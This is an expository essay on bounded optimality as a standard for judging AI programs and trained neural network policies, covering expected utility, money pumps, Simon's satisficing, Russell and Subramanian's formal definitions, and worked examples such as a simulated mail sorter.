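# Bounded optimality as a standard for judging trained AI policies

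## Ideal choice, limited machines and trained networks

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging machines that make decisions. It compares the program a machine runs with the best program the same machine could run, given its speed, its memory and the situations it will encounter. The older and more familiar standard compares each decision with the one an ideal reasoner would make if thinking took no time or effort. No real machine meets this standard except on simple problems.

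The choice between the two standards matters for AI because most current systems are neural networks that cost a lot to train and have only finite hardware and limited time for each answer. It also matters because some influential arguments about the risks of advanced AI depend on the assumption that capable systems will choose much as the ideal reasoner would.

### Expected utility and coherence

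Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of ideal choice under uncertainty. A utility is a number that measures how strongly a decision-maker prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the decision-maker performs the act:

EU(act) = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

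The ideal reasoner takes the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry in any weather, for a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If carrying the umbrella has a utility of 4, staying dry without it 8, and getting wet 2, the outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

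Expected utility theory leaves open what a person should want and requires only that the person's preferences fit together. Choices are coherent, in the sense used here, when they can all be described as maximizing the expected value of one utility function. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, *Money-Pump Arguments* derives this property from four conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that the agent can rank any two options, possibly as equal. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Continuity, roughly, rules out preferring one thing infinitely more than another.

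The usual argument for these conditions is that an agent who violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Suppose a university offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000 a year, in 1955 money. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 because of the prestige, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in salary is too much to give up, so her preferences form a cycle. A dean who knows this charges her $20 for each of three swaps, from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. She ends up with the contract she started with and has lost $60. Philosophers call such a cycle of trades a money pump. Her way of choosing is also a dominated strategy,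 meaning that some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Here, she would have kept the same contract and the $60 by refusing every trade.

One reply is that she should have looked ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that the second trade leads to the third, and stop after the first with a contract she likes better than her original one. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this reply and reorders the offers so that looking ahead leads her to lose money. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to let her keep the full professorship and end the discussion. If she refuses, he offers to exchange it for the associate post, and if she refuses again, for the assistant post. Reasoning backward, she sees that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing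 between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate one. So at the first offer she is choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and she pays to keep the contract she already had.

This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences, but the case for the whole theory is less complete. The same book offers only something close to a money pump in support of continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to expected utility theory: infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

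*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that defends expected utility as a way to think about advanced AI, concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. An agent with a perfectly good goal may still contradict itself because finding the contradiction would take more time than it has.

### Policies and how training produces them

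A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. In the simplest mathematical setting, the agent can see the complete state of its world, and the textbook chapter *Decision Processes* defines a policy as a function from states to actions. With two states and two actions, there are only four policies. A policy's expected value in a state is how much reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

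Language models fit the same description on a much larger scale. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the text so far as the state and the model's vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words) as the available actions. The model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every token. The system either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

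A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have many billions of them. The weights start out more or less random, and so does the network's behavior. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over an enormous number of steps, in whatever direction improves a score. The main training methods differ in what they score.

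In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Imitation learning uses no reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes its training data as a fixed set of situations paired with the actions an expert took in them. This is useful when people can demonstrate a skill but cannot write it as code. The simplest version, behavior cloning, trains the network to output the expert's action in each recorded situation. Prediction works in nearly the same way but uses ordinary text instead of demonstrations, and the algorithm raises the probability of the token that came next. Developers of language models usually begin with prediction on a huge body of text and apply the other methods afterward.

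These methods don't all have the same objective, which affects how the resulting policy should be judged. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes imitation as replacing the aim of maximizing reward with that of replicating an expert. A network that perfectly copies a mediocre driver has met its training objective, but it drives no better than that driver.

### Computing in advance and computing on the spot

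Training a large network can take months, while a single pass through the finished network takes a fraction of a second. These two kinds of computation are easy to confuse. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described an extreme case of each. One perfect chess machine would calculate at each turn, following every line of play to the end of the game. Another would do no calculation during play, and would instead look up the correct move in a dictionary of every possible position. Shannon estimated that the dictionary would need roughly 10⁴³ entries and dismissed the design as unfeasible.

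A trained network is closer to the dictionary. Most of the computation happens beforehand, and each later decision takes only one fast pass through the weights. This is called amortized decision-making. But a network has far fewer than 10⁴³ weights, so it cannot hold a separate entry for each position. The same weights have to handle positions that never came up in training, and they will handle some better than others.

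The alternative is search, which means generating and comparing possible futures at the moment of decision. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes one common form, in which the system samples several sequences of actions, uses a model of its environment to estimate how each would turn out, performs only the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the process at the next time step. Another form grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction between planning at decision time and planning in the background. Many systems combine the two, for instance by using a trained network to evaluate the positions that a search reaches. The computation for training is done once and serves every decision the network later makes, whereas search requires new computation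 for each decision and has to finish before the answer is due.

### Why the ideal action is usually out of reach

Choosing ideally in chess takes more computation than any machine can perform. The game involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is in principle a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a player could find a perfect move by following all lines of play to their ends and working backward. Shannon took 30 as the typical number of legal moves, which gives about a thousand possibilities for one move by White and a reply by Black. Each further pair of moves multiplies the total by about a thousand. The table shows the consequences for a machine that examines a million lines per second.

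| Moves by each side | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 40 (a typical game) | 10¹²⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁶ years |

Shannon's figure for the last row was "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is a correct but very loose lower bound. Faster hardware barely helps. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second, or 200 times Shannon's rate. Looking one more move ahead for each side by exhaustive calculation requires a thousand times as much computation, so even Deep Blue's speed would not be enough to do it in the same time.

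Chess programs still play superbly. They ignore most lines and estimate the value of the positions where they stop searching. Shannon sketched such a valuation, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small corrections for factors such as mobility. He thought the sensible goal was skillful play, since perfect play was impractical and merely legal play was trivial.

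The ideal action can sometimes be found even when the tree of possibilities is large. In Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary notation identifies a winning move whenever one exists. Chess has no known shortcut of this kind, and most practical decisions resemble chess in this respect. Many are harder still, because the rules are uncertain and chance plays a part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* relates an example from the philosopher John Pollock, who imagined a person facing 300 decisions in a week with two options each. That makes 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁰, not counting contingency plans.

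Even checking one's own beliefs for consistency can be impossible in practice. The same article reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak that only 140 logically independent beliefs produce about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to test, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. So a real agent cannot make sure its beliefs are coherent by inspecting all of them.

Trying to meet the standard of ideal choice can also be a mistake. Leonard Savage, a statistician quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics the person already accepts, so the theory treats it as known, and the person must compute it to comply fully. If the computation costs more than the prize, a sensible person guesses. Savage wondered whether the theory could include the cost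 of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox.

### Simon's complaint

The economist Herbert Simon had by then spent more than a decade arguing that ideal choice was the wrong standard. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser that had only the information and computing power of real organisms. He soon named the idea bounded rationality. Its best-known part is satisficing, which means setting a level of aspiration, examining options as they turn up, and taking the first one that reaches that level. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. The level can rise when good offers are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Simon tried the approach on two chess positions in which looking eight moves ahead for each side gave about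 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Satisficing doesn't specify how high the aspiration level should be. A buyer who takes the first car on the lot has satisficed with a very low threshold, and finding a good threshold may be as hard as finding the best car. Simon recognized this problem and showed that the house seller could calculate an ideal asking price for each day by working backward from the last day, but only with nearly complete information about future offers. His realistic seller starts with a high price and adjusts it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon said that a decision-maker with limited computing power can find either the best solution to a simplified problem or a good enough solution to a more realistic one. He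 held that neither approach is better in general.

Simon also remarked in 1955 that the shortcuts organisms use may not be the best ones available, even with the computation they can manage. Bounded optimality turns that remark into a test. There is still a best answer, but it is the best among feasible programs, those that the machine can run in the time it has.

Bounded optimality raises three questions about trained policies. The first is whether training brings a network close to the best feasible program, or whether much better programs exist for the same hardware. The second is which lapses from ideal choice, such as circular preferences or inconsistent beliefs, even the best feasible program would show, since only those are acceptable under this standard. The third is how much of one argument about AI risk still holds if advanced AI systems can do no better than run the best program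 their machines allow. That argument, which *There are no coherence theorems* summarizes, is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore behave like maximizers of expected utility.

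## Bounded optimality defined

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave bounded optimality a full mathematical definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They argued that AI theory at the time described ideal reasoners that nobody could build, so builders of working systems often ignored it and relied on trial and error. They wanted a property that designers could prove a system had and that would be worth having in a running system. They compared four candidates: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality.

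### Perfect and calculative rationality

A perfectly rational agent maximizes expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. This doesn't require omniscience, but it does require the agent to choose without taking any time to compute, so Russell and Subramanian concluded that no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started to deliberate. This standard drops the requirement that the answer be immediate. Much early AI research aimed for it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought researchers should first work out what machines could do in principle and worry about speed later, and Russell and Subramanian thought he was probably right for that period. But the answer can come far too late. They write that a calculatively rational chess program finds the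 right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

The usual remedy was to start from a program of this kind and speed it up with shortcuts and approximations. Russell and Subramanian suspected this was a poor starting point for finding the best fast program, though they said they could not prove it.

### Metalevel rationality and the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good called metalevel rationality "type II" rationality, to distinguish it from the ordinary kind, type I. Good (1971), in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, defined type II rationality as the recommendation to maximize expected utility while allowing for the cost of theorizing. A person who follows it accepts that some judgments will stay rough and may need revision.

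Suppose a chess player has three minutes for a move, and each step of thought examines one more position. A type II rational player carries out the series of steps that leads to the best move, out of all the series that fit into three minutes. This improves on calculative rationality because the player always moves in time. But choosing the series of steps is also a decision problem, and often a harder one than choosing the move, since there are far more ways to explore a tree of positions than there are legal moves. The player has to solve it within the same three minutes.

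Horvitz and Breese (1990) studied this trade-off in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. Time a machine spends reasoning about its own reasoning is time it can't spend on the problem itself, so they looked for the best way to divide its time between the two. Simple versions of the idea work well, as in the many chess programs that use fixed rules to limit how far ahead they look. Russell and Subramanian accepted that such rules were useful but saw no reason to think they were the best available.

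The deeper difficulty is a regress, which seems to be the paradox Savage suspected when he wondered whether decision theory could include the cost of thinking. In *Ties*, a chapter on knowledge and rational choice, Weatherson (2024) traces the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". The economist John Conlisk later formalized the problem. Let P be a decision problem, and let F(P) be the same problem with the cost of solving P included. Solving F(P) also has a cost, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on without end. An agent could stop after a few levels, but any stopping point looks arbitrary, and Weatherson points out that F(F(P)) may be harder to solve than P.

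Weatherson proposes that a rational agent has to do what the best solution to F(P) prescribes, but does not have to work out that solution. He credits part of the motivation to a 1997 article by Russell. Someone who programs a machine with limited powers gives it rules that will serve it well. The machine has to follow the rules, but it does not have to be able to derive them or know why they are good. The regress never begins because the machine never has to solve the higher-level problem.

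Weatherson defends stopping at F(P) rather than P by comparing limited computation to missing information. Nobody calls a walker irrational for not knowing whether it will rain. Expected utility already allows for ignorance, and limits on computing power are just as real as limits on knowledge. He develops Conlisk's joke about Martian economists whose models include limits on computation but assume that everyone has complete information. If a colleague proposed adding ignorance to the models, the Martians could object that an agent may also be ignorant about the problem of choosing under ignorance, and so on forever. Economists on Earth would not give up expected utility because of that objection, so they should not accept the corresponding argument about computation either.

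Russell and Subramanian had made a similar move. They asked which program is best for all the decisions a machine will face, rather than which deliberation is best for a particular decision. Finding a good program still takes work, but the designer does it before the machine starts running, and every later decision benefits. They allowed that Good may have had something like this in mind. By their account, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when a designer builds a machine for one decision in one situation.

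### Horvitz's earlier use of the term

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had already used the term "bounded optimality" in work on medical decision systems. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a system in an intensive care unit that has to estimate the probability of a respiratory condition before deciding on a costly treatment. It can use random sampling, which keeps getting more precise as it runs, or a method that considers only the most important relationships among the symptoms and so improves quickly at first and slowly afterward. Horvitz valued an estimate by its precision, discounted for the patient's wait. In the original situation, sampling reaches the higher maximum value. If the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, delay does more harm and the rougher method is the better choice. Under severe time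 pressure, a stored default can be worth more than any estimate the system could compute.

Horvitz's formal condition required a system to select, for a given problem and amount of resources, the available strategy with the highest value after deducting for the computation used. Because the system makes this choice problem by problem, the condition is closer to metalevel rationality than to the later definition. It also leads to the regress, and Horvitz said in a footnote that designers would have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent on choosing strategies.

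On his later web page *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz defines the goal more broadly, as optimizing a system's expected utility over a sequence of challenges, given its hardware and the distribution of challenges in its environment. He distinguishes classes of bounded optimality by which features of the system a designer can change.

### The definitions

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, time passes in steps. At each step, an agent receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors register, and performs an action, which may be to do nothing.

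The *agent function*, f, maps each possible history of percepts to an action. It describes what the agent does but not how the agent decides to do it. Because "do nothing yet" is one of the possible actions, f also captures when the agent acts. Two agents that reach the same decisions at different speeds therefore have different agent functions, so the definition accounts for the time an agent spends thinking.

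At each time step, the *machine* M takes a program, the current contents of its memory and the new percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and produces new memory contents and an action. L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. For a program l in L_M, Agent(l, M) is the agent function that results from running l on M. Running the same program on a faster machine usually results in a different agent function, because its decisions arrive sooner.

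An agent function is *feasible* on M if some program produces it there:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

The set of feasible functions is much smaller than the set M could compute with unlimited time. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right outputs, but it is feasible only if some program gives each right output when it is due.

The last part is a *utility function*, U, which assigns a number to each possible history of the environment. Running program l on machine M in environment E produces a history, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. A designer who doesn't know which environment the machine will encounter can give each possibility a probability p(E) and take the average:

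V(l, M, **E**) = sum, over all environments E in the set **E**, of p(E) × V(l, M, E)

It is now possible to state perfect rationality and bounded optimality side by side. "Argmax" means whichever item gives the highest value.

Perfect rationality: f_opt = argmax, over all agent functions f, of V(f, **E**)

Bounded optimality: l_opt = argmax, over all programs l in L_M, of V(l, M, **E**)

The two definitions use the same measure of value but different sets of candidates. The perfectly rational function f_opt is the best of all possible agent functions and doesn't depend on the machine. In most interesting environments, no real machine can implement it. The bounded-optimal program l_opt is the best program that M can run. Since L_M is finite, it always contains at least one best program, so the standard can always be met in principle.

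The definitions also make it possible to divide a program's shortfall from the ideal into two parts:

V(f_opt) − V(l) = [V(f_opt) − V(l_opt)] + [V(l_opt) − V(l)]

The difference between f_opt and l_opt is due to the limits of the machine, and no programmer can reduce it. The difference between l_opt and l is the optimality gap, which a better program would close. Comparing a program only with ideal choice measures the sum of these differences, without showing how much of it is avoidable.

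The utility function in these formulas belongs to the designer, or to whoever is judging the machine. Russell and Subramanian placed it outside both the agent and the environment. A bounded-optimal program may represent the function explicitly, but the definition doesn't require it to do so, or to calculate expected utilities or have preferences of its own. On a small enough machine, the best program could be a short list of fixed reactions.

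### Chess on a small computer

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the definition with chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That memory holds 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so the number of possible programs is 2 to the power 2²⁶, which has about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess. If the computer plays under tournament rules against a given population of human grandmasters, at least one program, which they did not identify, must have the highest expected score. Any program with that score is l_opt.

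The definition guarantees that a best program exists but gives no method for finding it, and there are too many candidates to test them all. The best program would also be different with more memory, a longer time limit or weaker opponents.

The example also shows why a program that calculates the right move can fail to be perfectly rational. A program that searches every line to the end of the game is easy to write, but in a tournament it would lose on time before finishing its search. The ideal player's function accounts for the clock, so this program does not implement it.

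A limited machine may also do best by following a different strategy from the ideal reasoner's, rather than a less accurate version of the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. When unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium strategy is to defect. But Abraham Neyman proved that if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Russell and Subramanian regarded this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

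### A worked example with three procedures

Chess is too complicated to solve, but a smaller problem allows exact answers. Suppose a machine has to act once, before a deadline, and has three decision procedures. Each procedure runs for a fixed time and then recommends an action. A procedure's quality is the expected reward from taking the action it recommends.

- A has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
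- B has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- C has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and a signal announces it when it comes. The machine then takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. If it has completed none, it gets nothing. A program is a list of procedures to run in order.

Suppose the machine runs only B. It finishes after 5 seconds, and the deadline has a 0.5 chance of coming later than that, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only C gives a better answer but finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which makes B the better choice.

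On a machine twice as fast, B takes 2.5 seconds and is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. C takes 3.5 seconds and is worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, so C is now better. This calculation applies Russell and Subramanian's rule but does not appear in their paper. The table repeats it for every list that runs the procedures in order of quality.

| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
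|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| A, then C | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| B, then C | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The many ties arise because the numbers in this example make each procedure's quality proportional to its running time. "B, then C" ties for best on both machines, but on the original machine C would not finish until 12 seconds had passed, so in practice the program is just B.

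A designer who looked only at the quality of the answers would install C on both machines, giving up 16 percent of the achievable value on the original machine. C's better answers are also no reason to criticize the original machine for running B. An agent that could take C's recommended action instantly would be worth 0.7. Even with B, the best program it can run, the original machine falls short of that by 0.45. Installing C instead would lose another 0.04, and only that 0.04 would be a fault in the program. On the faster machine, installing B would lose 0.08, and that loss would be a fault because C was available.

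The best kind of program also depends on how delay affects the value of an answer. With a known deadline, Russell and Subramanian proved that it is enough to run the single best procedure that finishes in time. For a deadline of exactly 6 seconds, that procedure is B. If every second of delay lowers the value by a fixed amount, it is enough to run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its time penalty. When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in turn can help, because a quick, rough answer is available if the deadline comes early.

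### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested this last idea on a simulated mail-sorting machine. The machine photographs each letter, reads the zip code and sends the letter to the matching bin. If it can't finish before the next letter arrives, it has to send the current one to a reject bin. An existing machine of this type used a single neural network on a chip. A larger network reads more accurately but takes longer.

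In the simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for t seconds read the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59 percent for 1 second, 83 percent for 2 seconds and 99 percent for 5 seconds. A correctly sorted letter was worth 1 and a missorted one 0. The time between letters varied at random around an average.

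Russell and Subramanian proved that at least one best sequence runs its networks in increasing order of quality, which leaves 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. They gave a dynamic programming method that builds the best long sequences out of the best shorter ones. The number of steps is roughly the square of the number of networks, multiplied by their total running time, or about 1.3 million here. The designer does this computation once, before the machine sorts any mail.

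Both the best sequence and the best single network had their highest overall performance at around 6 letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7 percent better. The improvement came entirely from better use of the same chip. When the next letter arrives early, a machine still running one long network has no answer and must reject the current letter, but a machine that has already run a short network has a reasonable guess.

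Simple rules of thumb did less well. A network chosen to finish before the next letter half the time matched the best single network when letters came very fast, but fell far behind when they were more than about 5 seconds apart. A network chosen to finish 90 percent of the time did poorly when letters came fast but caught up when they came more slowly. In another test, with letters arriving 20 seconds apart on average, the sequence's advantage over the best single network grew as arrival times became more variable.

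The 7 percent comes from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, so it is little evidence about real post offices. The proof of optimality also covers only a small class of programs, those that run some of the 40 networks in a fixed order. A program in which a later network used an earlier one's partial results would be outside this class and might do better. Russell and Subramanian listed such cases as future work. They also proved a limit on the loss when the procedures and the estimates of their quality are learned.

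### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Exact bounded optimality is very hard to prove for any large class of programs, and a small change in the hardware can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a weaker standard, modeled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. A method that sorts n items in about n log n steps counts as a real advance over one that needs n² steps, but making each step twice as fast does not, because the speedup stays at a factor of two however long the list becomes.

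In its simpler form, the definition says that program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**) for every program l′ in L_M

where kM is machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. The program under evaluation runs on the improved machine, and all the others stay on the original. If l can then equal the best of them, it meets the standard. With k = 1, this is ordinary bounded optimality. The definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing more time because programs in this setting decide for themselves how long to think. Slowing down the whole environment would have the same effect but would be less realistic.

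The other form applies to environments whose complexity can keep growing, such as route-planning problems with any number of cities. It compares the lowest value each program obtains at each level of complexity, and the same k must work for every level above some threshold. If one program's computation doubles with every added city while a competing program's grows with the square of the number of cities, the slower program's disadvantage eventually exceeds any fixed k. Russell and Subramanian proved that the usual definition of an optimal algorithm is a special case of theirs, for tasks in which only correct answers have value and earlier answers are worth more.

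The weaker standard let them build what they called a universal program, which works without being designed for a particular kind of time pressure. It runs a series of programs, each designed for a fixed deadline twice as long as the last (1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on). With procedures A, B and C, the best choices for the first four deadlines are to do nothing, run A, run A again, and run C.

The universal program needs a machine at least four times faster to match a program designed for the actual deadline. Suppose the machine is interrupted after t seconds. One of the programs in the series was designed for a deadline of at least t but less than 2t, and its answer is as good as any program could have produced by time t. The machine must first run all the shorter programs that precede it. Since each deadline is double the previous one, running the whole series up to and including this program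 takes less than twice its deadline, and so less than 4t. A machine four times faster finishes within t seconds. If the individual programs meet only the asymptotic standard and need faster machines themselves, the required speedup is four times the largest of their constants.

In the example, the universal program on the faster machine completes A after half a second and C after 2.75 seconds. One of the best programs on the original machine, "A, then B", completes A after 2 seconds and B after 7. The universal program therefore always has an answer at least as good as that program's. But on the original machine, the universal program completes C only after 11 seconds, and its value is only 0.16, compared with the best possible 0.25. This comparison follows from the paper's formula but is not in the paper.

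The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops at the signal. If each second of delay reduces utility, the designer has to specify how good an answer must be before the program can stop. Russell and Subramanian called this an aspiration level, Simon's term from his work on satisficing. In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on a machine four times faster sorted more letters, and sorted them more accurately, than programs tailored to each arrival rate on the original machine. This result confirms the theorem, but because the universal program had a faster machine, the result isn't evidence that the program uses its hardware efficiently.

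### What an unspecified constant gives away

The definition requires only that some k exists. Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with a program that met the definition unless k was enormous, but they set no limit on k, so the standard can be very weak.

The three procedures show how weak the asymptotic standard is. Running C alone on the original machine is worth 0.21, which is less than the best possible 0.25. C would reach 0.25 on a machine about 9 percent faster, so it meets the standard with k of about 1.09, which seems reasonable. But a procedure D that gave answers of the same quality as C and took 7,000 seconds would be worth nothing on the original machine, because the deadline always comes within 10 seconds. D would still meet the standard, because it would reach 0.25 on a machine about 1,089 times faster. Without a limit on k, even a program that makes the ideal choice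 10⁵⁰ times too slowly would pass, although Russell and Subramanian rejected calculative rationality because of that sort of delay.

The version of the definition for increasingly complex environments excludes some of these cases, because a program whose delay grows faster than its competitors' eventually fails. It still permits any fixed delay. A program that is 1,000 times too slow is useless to someone with one machine and a real deadline, however well its running time scales.

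Calling a program asymptotically bounded-optimal is therefore informative only with a value for k, or at least an upper limit. This constant measures how much more hardware the program would need to match the best program for the hardware it has. Any better program that runs on the same machine establishes a minimum for k, even if the best program is unknown.

A larger k doesn't help every program. Procedure A never gives an answer of quality above 0.2, so no increase in speed brings it to 0.25, and A alone fails the asymptotic standard for every k. Similarly, a trained neural network that makes one pass for each decision gives the same answers sooner on a faster machine. If its answers on the original machine are worse than another program's for reasons other than lateness, extra speed can't make up the difference. Extra memory doesn't help either, because the number of weights is fixed.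 The allowance for better hardware mainly helps programs that can use more computation to make better decisions, for instance by searching further ahead.

### Later restatements

Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable in practice, that designers can build programs that provably have it, and that the field of AI can usefully be characterized as the study of it. They expected little disagreement about the first claim and supported the second with the mail sorter and their theorems. They wrote that the third might or might not stand the test of time.

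Russell restated his argument for that claim in 1997 and updated it in 2016, both times presenting bounded optimality as the outcome of a series of changes in how researchers defined intelligence. He argued that the field needs a definition precise enough for general results to accumulate, and that bounded optimality is closer than perfect rationality both to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and to what engineers can build. Weatherson draws on the 1997 version to argue that a boundedly optimal machine may not need to reflect on its rules while it follows them, but benefits from knowing where they stop working, so that it can switch to something more complicated when the extra effort is justified. Psychologists have since applied a closely related idea, called resource-rational analysis, to human thinking.

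Russell and Subramanian also expected that the details of the best programs might be arcane and that learning would play a large part in finding them. Their analysis of learning assumed that a learning algorithm outside the agent produces the decision procedures before the agent uses them. They left open how the definition should apply to an agent that keeps learning while it acts. If such an agent's program is too small to hold everything useful, the program may have no single best configuration, and the agent would have to keep rewriting it as circumstances change.

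## What counts as the machine, the environment and the goal

Bounded optimality can be used to judge a program only after someone specifies a machine M, a set of environments **E** and a utility function U. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) call such a specification an optimal program problem, and it determines the set of best programs. Russell and Subramanian could simply state the three inputs for their mail sorter. For a trained neural network, there is no agreed way to choose any of them, and a network that is close to optimal under one choice can be far from optimal under another.

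### The machine

A trained network's program is its weights. Which other programs the machine could run depends on how much of the system counts as the machine. An evaluator can include the network's design, meaning its layers and connections, so that only the weights can vary. A looser choice is to limit the number of weights or arithmetic operations and allow any network design within that limit. The loosest is to fix only the chip and allow any code that runs on it.

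Suppose the mail sorter's chip runs a single network that takes 5 seconds per letter, and training has found the best weights for it. On Russell and Subramanian's accuracy curve, the network reads 98.9 percent of zip codes correctly. Suppose also that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and that a rejected letter is worth nothing. The network finishes in time for half of the letters, so its value is 0.5 × 0.989 = 0.494.

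If only the weights can vary, the network is bounded-optimal because no other weights do better. If the designer may install any single network of the same size or smaller, the best one takes 2 seconds and has a value of 0.8 × 0.835 = 0.668. If the chip may run any code, it can do better by running two networks in sequence. Assuming that a network's size is proportional to its running time, there is room for a 1-second network followed by a 3-second network. The chip acts on the first network's answer if the next letter comes between 1 and 4 seconds, and on the second network's answer if the letter comes later. This program has a value of 0.3 × 0.593 + 0.6 × 0.933 = 0.738.

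| What the designer may change | Best value | Share achieved by the 5-second network |
|---|---|---|
| The weights only | 0.494 | 100% |
| The network, up to the same size | 0.668 | 74% |
| Any code on the same chip | at least 0.738 | at most 67% |

The policy is the same in every row, but its slowness counts as a limit of the machine in the first row and as a fault of the program in the other two. The last row contains only bounds because nobody knows the best code for the chip. For example, a program might score higher if its second network reused partial results from the first.

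What to hold fixed depends on the question. Someone asking whether training succeeded should fix the network design, while someone comparing designs needs to fix a budget instead. Fixing only the chip is closest to Russell and Subramanian's definition, and it is the natural choice for asking how much better the same hardware could behave.

A budget also needs a unit, such as weights or operations, because a network can have few of one and many of the other. A network that applies the same layer many times performs many operations with few weights. A mixture-of-experts model performs relatively few operations for its number of weights, because it uses only some of them for each token.

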